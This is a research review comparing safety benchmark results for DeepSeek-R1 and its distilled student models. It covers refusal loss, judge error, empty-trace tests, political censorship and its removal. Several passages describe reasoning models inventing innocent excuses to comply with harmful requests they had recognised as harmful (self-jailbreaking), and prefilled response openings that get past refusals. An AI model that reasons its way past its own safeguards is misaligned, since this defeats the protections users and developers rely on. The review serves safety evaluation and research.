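Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested only the 70-billion-parameter student, but they compared it with both R1 and its real starting model. GPT-4o judged the final answers. The tests were:

- AIR-Bench, with 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies
- 377 requests for help with cyberattacks
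- 500 attempts to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run programs
- 200 conversations in which the model is told to trick a simulated victim into giving up information or running malware

| Safe-response rate (%) | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Cyberattack requests | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Code interpreter misuse | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
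| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

R1 was about 6 points safer than the student on AIR-Bench and on the code interpreter test, but the student was three times as likely as R1 to respond safely to cyberattack requests. R1 helped with 93% of those requests, so its caution on StrongReject did not extend to them.

R1 also scored below Llama on all four tests. A student that moved part of the way from Llama's behaviour towards R1's would score between them, as it did on cyberattack requests. On AIR-Bench and the code interpreter test, the student scored below both. Copying R1 can't fully explain those two results, because R1 was safer than the student.

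### The student that had refusals to lose

The same table gives the cleanest evidence that distillation weakened refusals, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is the model DeepSeek fine-tuned. The safe-response rate fell on every test. It fell 27 points on the code interpreter test, or 136 of 500 prompts. The 7-point fall on AIR-Bench is moderate, but with almost 5,700 prompts it is very unlikely to be chance. The 5-point fall on cyberattack requests is about 18 prompts and could be chance. On phishing, the rate had little room to fall, since Llama itself went along with the attack in 96% of conversations.

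The fall on AIR-Bench averaged 7 points, but it also varied by subject. Llama was more than 20 points safer than the student in categories such as security risks and operational misuse, while the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

Zhou and colleagues also asked how harmful the unsafe answers were. On the AIR-Bench questions that both models had answered unsafely, the student's answers got higher scores from two reward models, which are trained to rate how helpful a response is. In the phishing conversations, a grader scored the student's persuasion and related skills at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama. A safe-response rate counts a vague unsafe answer and a detailed one the same way, so it probably understates the change in risk when the new model is also more capable.

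On 250 harmless questions worded to look suspicious, the student refused 13 fully or partly and Llama refused 8. Asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information. The difference in refusals is small, but if distillation had simply made the model more willing to answer everything, the student would have refused fewer questions than Llama.

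In the fourth version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues list the student's poorer safety among their four main findings and conclude that it was worse "consistently in all the safety tests". However, their own results include an exception. On 810 prompts that included disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate was 82.1% for Llama and 74.6% for the student. Both did badly, but the student did somewhat better. The 70-billion-parameter student also did relatively well on Jiang and colleagues' disguised prompts. Reasoning before answering may help because it gives a model a chance to notice what a disguised request is really for. Zhou and colleagues saw R1 do this in some cases, although in others it noticed the problem and went ahead anyway.

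Jiang and colleagues compared the same two models by collecting their responses to StrongReject and WildJailbreak and screening them with a safety classifier, which left 350 pairs. GPT-4o then judged which response in each pair was safer. It favoured Llama in 45.7% of pairs and the student in 32.3%, with no winner in about a fifth. Zhou and colleagues also found the student less safe. The size of the change is harder to judge, because the screened pairs are not a random sample and a response can be less safe than another without being dangerous.

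The third study of this pair, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), found mixed results. The researchers, who work at the telecommunications company China Unicom, used a Chinese-language benchmark called CHiSafetyBench, which has two parts. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions about which content is risky. In the other, it gets risky questions that it should decline, and the researchers count how often it refuses, how often it responds responsibly and how often its reply is harmful.

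| CHiSafetyBench (%) | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified correctly | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Risky questions refused | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Responsible replies | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| Harmful replies | 6.9 | 3.5 |

The student got worse at recognising risky content and slightly better at handling risky questions. Judging by the percentages, the set had 463 questions, so harmful replies fell from 32 to 16. The student refused more questions about what the benchmark calls violations of values, which include violence and pornography (81.2% against 72.2%), but fewer questions involving discrimination (19.8% against 25.9%).

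Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text in pretraining, and that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples improved its Chinese enough for it to understand the prompts. That is plausible, and it would mean that the student's better Chinese hid part of any loss of caution. It also means this result should not carry much weight for users who write in English.

### The five that began as base models

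For the other five students, the published evidence is mostly sibling comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as a comparison "before and after distillation", but apart from the 70-billion-parameter pair, they used instruction-tuned models that DeepSeek had not started from. Read as a choice between two downloads, their results look like this:

| Size and family | Refused: instruction-tuned model | Refused: student | Harmful replies: instruction-tuned model | Harmful replies: student |
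|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B (mathematics) | 59.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B (mathematics) | 64.2 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 | 59.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The differences are small compared with those on English benchmarks. Averaged over all six pairs, including the 70-billion-parameter one, the refusal rate fell from 60.7% to 59.4%, the share of responsible replies from 55.6% to 50.7%, and the share of harmful replies from 5.6% to 3.1%. The change in harmful replies depended on how well the starting model did. The instruction-tuned Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave no harmful replies, and their distilled versions gave a few. The two small mathematics models did poorly on this measure, and their distilled versions did better.

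The distilled models did surprisingly well here, given that DeepSeek built them from base models with SFT alone. DeepSeek's training set may have included some refusals among the responses to general requests, but outsiders can't check.

An English-language test gives a much larger gap. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) at the Qatar Computing Research Institute ran 121 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Their safety alignment score averages nine tests of whether a model handles harmful or toxic prompts safely. Llama3.1-8B scored 96.6 and the student of that size scored 73.4, a gap of 23 points. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 83.0. A base model would be unlikely to score 96.6, so the Llama in this comparison is probably the instruction-tuned version, whereas DeepSeek started from the base version. If so, this is another sibling comparison, and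 the 23 points do not measure what distillation removed.

The 8-billion-parameter student was less safe than the Llama model of the same size, but it was no more willing to answer harmless questions. It scored 89.2 for answering them, and Llama scored 90.3.

The best-known result from *aiXamine*, also a comparison of Llama3.1-8B with its student, is a drop in score from 56.9 to 2.6. The score measures how well a model does ordinary language exercises, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, when someone has altered the wording to mislead it. It does not measure refusals. Most of the exercises have two possible answers and the rest have three, so guessing would score at least 33%, and a score of 2.6 suggests that the student often gave no usable answer. The tests limited responses to 2,048 tokens, the same limit that probably held back some students in Javaheri and colleagues'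 comparison. Deniz and colleagues instead attribute the result to distillation's effect on the model's internal probabilities.

Deniz and colleagues also give R1 a safety alignment score of 97.4, but they tested an updated version from May 2025. The students were distilled from the January version, so the score is not reliable evidence of their teacher's safety.

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful prompts, and compared the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students with the actual Qwen2.5 base models that DeepSeek had used. They conclude that distilling reasoning in this simple way generally causes a "systematic degradation of safety alignment".

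Li and colleagues' more detailed results are less uniform. When they added adversarial text to the prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student resisted it better than its base model did, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student was about as vulnerable as its own. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did much worse than its baseline, with the attack success rate on one set rising from 7.9% to 58.6%. Because these prompts also contained adversarial text, that figure is not comparable with the plain tests above. The baseline is also not quite right, because Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while DeepSeek started from version 3.3. The pattern is still what one would expect if distillation mostly harms models that already refuse, since the Llama student became much more vulnerable while the Qwen students, whose base models refused little to begin with, did not get worse in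 this test.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the 70-billion-parameter student with Llama-3.1-70B, the base model from which Meta built Llama 3.3. GPT-4o judged the student's response safer in 76.6% of cases. So the student lost only part of the safety behavior Meta had trained into Llama 3.3, and it was still much safer than a model with no refusal training.

### Why the figures disagree

Safety results depend more on the prompt set than on almost anything else. Llama-3.3-70B scored 94.1 on safety alignment in *aiXamine*, 52.9% on AIR-Bench and 4.0% on the phishing conversations. The 70-billion-parameter student gave unsafe responses to 45% of the StrongReject prompts but harmful replies to only 3.5% of the Chinese questions. Much of that difference comes from what the questions ask for. StrongReject contains requests that a model should refuse, so complying is nearly always unsafe. On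 the Chinese set, Llama did not refuse nearly half of the questions but gave harmful replies to only 7%, so most of the questions must have a harmless answer. A study that uses such questions will find small changes because there is less harm to measure.

Judges make mistakes too. Before choosing Llama Guard, Jiang and colleagues had people label 360 responses from six reasoning models. The labellers were unsure about 88 of them, almost a quarter, and the group dropped those. On the remaining 272, the four automatic judges agreed with people to very different degrees:

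| Judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Searching for typical refusal phrases | 70.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 80.5% |
| HarmBench's fine-tuned judge | 80.9% |
| Llama Guard | 88.2% |

So the best judge was wrong about 12% of responses on the easier cases. That error rate is larger than the 7-point difference that Zhou and colleagues measured on AIR-Bench with another judge. Such differences can still be meaningful, because the same judge scores both models and many of its errors cancel out. But the errors don't cancel if the judge is less accurate on one model's style than the other's, and a long reasoning trace is very different in style from a short refusal.

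The Huawei group found a bias of this kind. Its judge, Qwen3Guard, sometimes flagged a trace that only discussed a harmful request before refusing it. In one example the judge rated the text safe about 80% of the time, controversial 10% and unsafe 10%. Li and colleagues ran the judge nine times on every response and took the majority verdict. This works well for that example, where the chance of at least five "unsafe" verdicts in nine runs is about 0.1%. But voting only removes random errors. If the judge wrongly flags a trace 60% of the time, taking the majority of nine runs raises the chance of a wrong verdict to about 73%.

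Sampling settings also change the results. A model at temperature 0 always picks its most probable next token, and higher temperatures add randomness. Jiang and colleagues found that higher temperatures made the students less safe. The share of prompts to which the 7-billion-parameter student gave five safe responses out of five fell from 30% to under 20%. Deniz and colleagues used temperature 0, while Li and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings, so the two studies would probably report different rates for the same student even on the same prompts.

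How many times the researchers ask matters as well. These are Jiang and colleagues' results on 60 StrongReject prompts, with five randomly sampled responses to each:

| Model | Average share of safe responses | Prompts with all five responses safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B student | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen-14B student | 58.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-70B student | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| R1 | 93.7% | 78.3% |

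If the 70-billion-parameter student had the same 60% chance of a safe response on every prompt, all five responses would be safe for only 0.6⁵, or 8%, of prompts. The actual figure is 33%, so the student refuses some requests reliably and others rarely. The second column matters more than the first when users can regenerate responses. Someone who asked five times would get at least one unsafe response to two-thirds of these requests from the student, and to about a fifth from R1.

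Finally, researchers have to decide whether the reasoning trace counts. Jiang and colleagues split the responses of R1 and its students into trace and answer and judged them separately:

| | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Trace safe, answer safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Trace unsafe, answer safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Trace safe, answer unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Trace unsafe, answer unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

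On StrongReject, 63.5% of the responses are safe if only the answer counts, and 41.1% if both the reasoning trace and the answer must be safe. That 22-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the students. Zhou and colleagues also found a difference, though a smaller one, on AIR-Bench, where 46.0% of the 70-billion-parameter student's answers were safe, compared with 40.4% of its traces. In one of their tests, the trace worked through several ways of breaking into the United Nations' computer network, but the answer was a polite refusal.

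The stricter rule, which also penalises unsafe traces, makes sense for judging how much harm a model can do, because anyone running a downloaded student can read its traces. It is less suitable for measuring how much safety was lost in distillation. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes no separate trace, so the rule can lower only the student's score. The Huawei study used this rule, but Zhou and colleagues scored only the final answers when they compared the 70-billion-parameter student with Llama. The student's 7-point fall on AIR-Bench and 27-point fall on the code interpreter test therefore come entirely from its final answers.

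## Why do refusals weaken when a small model learns to reason from traces?

Distillation could weaken refusals only in students whose starting models already refused. These are DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student and most of the students trained by outside groups. For DeepSeek's other five students, the question is why they refuse so much less than R1.

Refusals may weaken for several reasons, and more than one could be true. The training text may have contained too few refusals. Further training on any subject, even a harmless one, may weaken the refusals a model already has. Writing a long trace before answering may give a model more opportunity to generate reasons to comply. Or the effect may come from reasoning training in general, including RL, and not from distillation in particular.

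### R1's safety training came after the traces

DeepSeek used a safety reward in the last stage of R1's training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the safety grader scored the whole response, including the trace, while the helpfulness grader scored only the text after the trace. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used general prompts and the trained graders only in the final 400, to limit reward hacking. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier RL stage, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, only some of them about safety.

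The students never saw the result, because their traces came from Dev2, an earlier checkpoint that DeepSeek had trained without the safety grader.

The claim that the students saw few refusals in training is an inference. None of the five categories in their training data is safety, but some of the general samples came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3, and that data may well have included refusals.

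DeepSeek also trained R1's predecessor, Dev3, on the same samples. In effect, the students are small versions of Dev3, and R1 is Dev3 plus the last stage of RL. DeepSeek has not published a safety test of Dev3, which would show how much of R1's safety lead over its students came from that stage.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) is an indirect test on another model family. The researchers studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers release checkpoints from each stage of training. They used two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had a language model judge the final answers.

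| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Base model after RL on mathematics only | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| Reasoning version after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |

RL on mathematics left the base model about as unsafe as before, which one would expect if a base model becomes safe only when its training includes safety. The reasoning version was much safer after SFT, so learning to reason does not stop a base model from learning to refuse. Latif and colleagues caution that the branches differ in their data and objectives, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

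### Harmless training can erode refusals

A model can stop refusing harmful requests after training unrelated to safety. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) credit Qi and colleagues (2023) with showing that fine-tuning can unintentionally compromise a model's safety. The usual explanation is that the new training changes parameters that refusals depend on.

Refusals can weaken because the SFT objective counts only errors on the training text. If that text is all algebra, the loss doesn't increase when the model's response to a request for malware changes.

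*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without reasoning traces, using the general instruction-following dataset OpenOrca, and then measured refusals on three sets of harmful requests. In one set of results, the refusal rate fell to between 60.5% and 65.5%.

Reasoning data can do more damage. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, compared distilled models with the instruction-tuned models they started from, using GPT-4o to judge whether each model refused the StrongReject requests. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused 95.0% of them. It refused 49.4% after the s1 team fine-tuned it on a thousand R1 traces, and 46.0% when the OpenThoughts project instead fine-tuned it on a much larger set. The refusal rate of the 7-billion-parameter OpenThoughts student fell from 95.2% to 37.3%.

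Training on a thousand examples was enough to remove about half of the refusals. The s1 student also scored 37.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about format, down from 77.3% for its starting model. This suggests that the training overwrote much of what Alibaba had taught the model in instruction tuning, including refusal.

Refusals fell much less in DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, which refused 89.2% of the requests, compared with 95.6% for the Llama model it started from. Its IFEval score fell from 89.8% to 76.9%, and some of its failures were minor. In one case, a user asked for a response ending in a certain phrase, and the student added the word "the".

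Several differences could explain the smaller loss. The student is larger, and DeepSeek trained it with the lowest learning rate of the six, so each step changed it less. About a fifth of DeepSeek's samples were general requests, whereas the outside groups trained almost entirely on reasoning problems. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

Trace data may also be unusually bad for refusals because of how its responses begin. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training can be concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. An ordinary model that refuses tends to do so at once, with something like "I can't help with that". Reasoning traces begin differently. All three sample responses that DeepSeek published from its training set begin with "Okay" or "Alright" and then restate the task. A student that has learned to start every response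 this way is already past the first few tokens, where its starting model would have refused. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why so few traces can have such a large effect.

### What the trace does to the answer

If the opening of the response matters, changing it should bring refusals back. Jiang and colleagues tried this on all six of DeepSeek's students without any further training. They gave each student the StrongReject requests under four conditions:

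- The student wrote its trace as usual.
- The software inserted an empty trace, so the student had to answer immediately.
- The software inserted a one-sentence trace to the effect that the request needed little thought.
- The software kept the student reasoning by the s1 team's method, until it had blocked the end of the trace ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

| Student | Usual trace | Empty trace | One-sentence trace | Forced long trace |
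|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 |
| Llama-70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |

The figures are safe-response rates in percent. With an empty trace, every student, including the five that had started as base models, responded safely to nearly every request.

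Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because Llama Guard judged the whole response and an empty trace contains nothing unsafe. But when the group had judged answers separately from their traces, only 63.5% were safe on this set. Leaving out the trace alone can't account for a rise to 99%, so the answers themselves must have changed.

The result makes it less likely that the students never learned to refuse. The five base-model students must have learned something like refusal, either from web pages in pretraining or from the V3 data in DeepSeek's training set. Some of DeepSeek's samples contained no trace. If the refusals in the V3 data were among them, the students would have learned to refuse mainly when no trace came first.

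A result from Zhao and colleagues fits this guess. They tested models on disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak set. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct refused 19.5% of them, while DeepSeek's student refused 28.3% with its usual trace and 89.1% with an empty one. Weakened refusals from Llama can't explain why the student with an empty trace refused more than four times as often as Llama did, so DeepSeek's data probably taught it some caution. The three outside students, trained almost entirely on reasoning problems, refused at most 15% of these requests, with or without a trace.

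With its usual trace, the 70-billion-parameter student scored far lower in Jiang and colleagues' study than in Zhao and colleagues' on the plain requests, and far higher on the disguised ones. The two groups scored safety differently. Jiang and colleagues counted any safe response but included the trace, while Zhao and colleagues counted only refusals in the final answer. The change between conditions within each study is therefore more reliable than any comparison between the studies.

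The empty-trace test also gives a rough way to separate damage to refusals from the effect of the trace. If a student still refuses less than its starting model when it has no trace to write, something other than the trace is responsible. These are the refusal rates that Zhao and colleagues measured on StrongReject:

| Student | Starting model | Student, usual trace | Student, empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|
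| OpenThinker-7B (OpenThoughts) | 95.2 | 37.3 | 79.8 |
| OpenThinker-32B (OpenThoughts) | 95.0 | 46.0 | 88.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 64.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6 | 89.2 | 99.2 |

OpenThinker-32B lost 49 points in training, and emptying the trace restored 42.5 of them. For this model, the trace seems to matter far more than lasting damage. The s1.1 model lost 46 points and recovered only 15, so most of its loss remained even without a trace. The 70-billion-parameter student shows no lasting damage by this measure. The split between the two causes is approximate, because students have always seen full traces and an empty one may change their answers because it is unfamiliar.

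Length alone does not explain the harm. When Jiang and colleagues forced students to write long traces, the traces were safer than usual for every student. The researchers suggest that the extra text gives a model more chances to reconsider. Both groups found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, but working out a harmful answer takes more words than refusing, so the length may be a result of complying rather than a cause.

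### Reasoning past a refusal

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, examined unsafe traces and found that reasoning models often made up innocent explanations for harmful requests. In a normal jailbreak, the user provides the false explanation, for example by pretending that a harmful request is for a novel. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model suggested in its trace that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request indicated this, and then gave the plan.

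They tested models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongReject, including DeepSeek's students and s1.1, and scored only the final answers. The comparison models, which had no reasoning training, gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. The comparison models were probably instruction-tuned, so for most of DeepSeek's students the gap also reflects safety training they never had. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the trace contained at least one sentence of this self-persuasion, so the rest need another explanation.

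The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked directly whether the StrongReject requests were safe, they correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model wrote in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal before complying.

To test whether the excuses caused the compliance, Yong and Bach measured two patterns in the internal activity of s1.1-7B, one associated with complying and the other with treating a request as harmful. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 on average and the harmfulness measure fell by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse, both measures barely changed. When they strengthened the harmfulness pattern just after an excuse, the model refused more often.

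This is good evidence that excuses in the trace push a model towards complying. Yong and Bach contrast this explanation with forgetting, in which training suppresses refusals. But the two are compatible, because a model can still recognise harm after losing much of its tendency to refuse. One of their own measurements supports this. Before s1.1-7B had written any of its trace, its compliance measure at the last token of the request was already strongly positive, while the same measure for the Qwen model it started from was strongly negative. So training had made the model more compliant even before it began to reason, and the excuses then added to the effect.

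A version of the model retrained with some safety examples gives similar evidence. About 37% of its safe responses still had self-jailbreaking sentences in the trace, but the model refused anyway. Such sentences seem to do the most harm when the model is already inclined to comply.

The trace is not equally dangerous in every model. Alibaba's Qwen3 models let the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the parameters, and Latif and colleagues tested four sizes both ways:

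| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off (%) | Unsafe answers, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4 billion | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8 billion | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Reasoning made every Qwen3 model less safe, but by at most 9 points, and the change in the 8-billion-parameter model was too small to distinguish from chance. Jiang and colleagues found changes of 44 to 76 points in DeepSeek's students. Part of the difference is that their scores included the trace. Another likely reason is that Alibaba built Qwen3 to work with or without reasoning, while DeepSeek did not include safety training for its students' traces. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, a 2025 study of four open models, found that the decision to refuse can occur anywhere along the trace, so safety training that covers only the start of an answer may miss it.

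### Is distillation to blame, or reasoning training in general?

If any training that produces long reasoning weakens refusals, a small model trained with RL should also have weaker refusals. Kini and colleagues sorted ten reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by training method into three groups, which they called SFT, RL and distillation, and compared each group with instruction-tuned models. They tested toxicity by having each model continue 1,200 text openings chosen to provoke offensive language, and stereotyping by having it respond to prejudiced statements.

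| Measure (%, lower is better) | Instruction-tuned | SFT group | RL group | Distillation group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyping, with a general jailbreak | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

No method was best on every measure. The SFT group was the most toxic and the RL group the most prone to stereotypes, while the distillation group stayed close to the instruction-tuned models on toxicity. The privacy test put people's personal details in the prompt, along with examples of declining to reveal them, and then asked for one of the details. The distillation group leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the instruction-tuned models and 82.7% for the SFT group.

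The group names are misleading. The SFT group consists of three s1.1 models, which are also distilled, since they learned from R1's traces. The distillation group consists of four of DeepSeek's students. So the two columns compare instruction-tuned models trained on a thousand reasoning traces with base models trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 mixed samples. The large difference between the columns suggests that the general samples taught DeepSeek's students some good behavior.

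All three models in the RL group also had some training by distillation. DeepScaleR began as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student, and the other two are Qwen3 models, which Alibaba trained partly by distillation.

Kini and colleagues tested refusals of harmful requests only in the distillation group. Those models had a safety score of about 20%, compared with 80% for the instruction-tuned models. The study doesn't show whether RL would have weakened refusals less.

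They propose a common cause for all these changes, which they call behavioural drift. They measured it as the KL divergence between a reasoning model's responses and those of its instruction-tuned counterpart, and found that models that had drifted further often behaved worse. However, drift and behaviour are only loosely related. On the toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, the 1.5-billion-parameter RL and distilled models had drifted almost equally far (346 and 357), yet average toxicity rose by 14 points in the RL group and by 3 in the distillation group. Long traces also inflate the measure, since small differences add up over thousands of tokens.

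Other evidence suggests that RL can weaken refusals without any teacher. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in UniReason, a model that learned mathematics through RL alone. R1 itself is a mixed case. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model and gave both some safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, with the outside filter off, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of DeepSeek's own 1,120 safety questions even after its final stage of RL, compared with 17.6% for V3.

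However, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with large-scale RL, refused 95.0% of the StrongReject requests in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Without an earlier checkpoint to test, they could not tell whether its refusals had survived the RL or Alibaba had restored them afterwards. Either way, a model of that size can reason well and still often refuse harmful requests.

### Which explanation fits which student?

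Erosion of refusal training can explain very little about the five students built on base models, because they had none to erode. The lack of safety training and the effect of the trace fit these students better. Together, they account for both main findings, that the students comply with many harmful requests when they reason but can refuse almost all of them when they don't. The students seem to lack practice in refusing after a trace or partway through one.

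The 70-billion-parameter student started with Llama's refusals. It scored nearly perfectly with an empty trace, which suggests that it kept most of them and that the trace is the main reason it complies more often. The student may still have lost some refusals, because Zhou and colleagues measured a much larger drop when it was asked to misuse a code interpreter, and nobody has run the empty-trace test on those requests. The s1.1 model is the clearest case of lost refusals, since it refused far less often than its starting model even without a trace.

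A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. It would start from a base model and its instruction-tuned version, such as Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and train copies of both on the same mathematics questions in four ways:

| Training | Explanation it tests | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| R1's answers with the traces removed | Any harmless training erodes refusals | The instruction-tuned model refuses less, even though it has learned no traces |
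| R1's traces and answers | The trace leads the model to comply | The model refuses less with its usual trace and recovers with an empty one |
| R1's traces and answers, plus refusals that follow a trace | The original data lacked safety lessons | The base model learns to refuse while reasoning |
| RL with no teacher | Reasoning training in general weakens refusals | The instruction-tuned model loses about as many refusals as the distilled copy |

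The researchers would test every copy with its usual trace and with an empty one, and have the same judge score only the final answers. They would also need to test both starting models, to show how much the base model refuses before any training, and match the amount of training text, because traces are much longer than short answers and the extra training might weaken refusals by itself.

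## Do students pick up the teacher's political refusals, biases or hidden traits?

DeepSeek's students refuse far fewer harmful requests than R1 does, but a teacher can still pass on other behavior. R1 avoids questions that are politically sensitive in China, and any teacher may have biases or preferences that its developer never noticed. Whether a student picks up such a trait seems to depend mostly on whether the training text contains it, whether the teacher and student started from the same parameters, and how many rounds of distillation the developer runs.

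### Questions about China

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors and other models answer. They took 96 sensitive topics, largely from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they dropped any question that at least one of three other models flagged as harmful. They then kept only the questions R1 censored.

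R1 censors all of these by construction, but it also censored nearly all of a fresh set of 30 questions per topic, including every question on 66 of the 96 topics. It almost always left its reasoning trace empty. In 97.3% of the 10,030 cases it gave a stock statement of the Chinese government's position, for example that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. In the rest it refused.

Naseh and colleagues found almost none of this censorship in the six students. Given the same 10,030 questions, the students censored between 15 and 30, mostly ones about the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek-V3, whose fine-tuning data supplied some of the students' general examples, censored 13.4% of them.

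Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three of the same students on 1,455 other China-sensitive prompts and found something very different:

| Student | Censored, Naseh and colleagues (%) | Refused, Cyberey and Evans (%) | Skipped the trace, Cyberey and Evans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.26 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.29 | 32.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |
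| Qwen-32B | 0.30 | 43.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama-8B | 0.25 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-70B | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |

The students skipped the trace on at most 3% of harmless prompts, so this was not their general behavior. The 32-billion-parameter student also refused 43.6% of the political prompts and 25.7% of the harmful ones.

The prompts explain some of the gap. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini censored about 83% of a public set of China-sensitive prompts because many of them were harmful apart from their political sensitivity. This was probably one of the two sets that Cyberey and Evans used. But the harmful prompts can't explain why the students skipped the reasoning trace on most prompts in one study and on almost none in the other.

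A likelier cause is how each group started the response. Cyberey and Evans ended each prompt with the marker that opens the trace, so the student could close the trace immediately. They note that DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker, which pushes the model into reasoning. The main text of *R1dacted* does not give the prompt template, but Naseh and colleagues did use DeepSeek's recommended temperature. If they also followed its advice on the line break, their students would have had little chance to skip the reasoning. The start of the response had a large effect on R1 itself. When Naseh and colleagues began its trace with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary, R1 answered 97.86% of the questions it had censored.

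So the students probably did learn R1's political behavior, and it shows mainly when they answer without reasoning. That fits the earlier finding that they refuse almost every harmful request when the reasoning trace is empty. Political questions, though, lead them to leave it empty on their own.

The Qwen students may have picked up their refusals from Alibaba's own models, which also avoid some of these subjects. The 70-billion-parameter student is a better test because it started from Meta's Llama 3.3. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) began a model's response with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let the model continue the list. They then had the model write six requests about each topic and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. The student refused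 requests in every category of China-sensitive topic they list, including Taiwan, human rights and protests. Llama refused none of these categories, so the student's refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training.

Political refusals can be hard to remove completely. The company Perplexity retrained the 70-billion-parameter student to answer political questions, and Rager and colleagues found no censorship in the full-precision version. But they found that a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, which needs less memory, refused ten groups of topics.

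Naseh and colleagues added censored responses about Taiwan to the s1 team's thousand reasoning traces and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With ten censored examples, the student censored its answers to 82% of 200 new Taiwan questions, and with thirty it censored 95.5%. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. The censorship also spread to other political topics, and the student began to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions.

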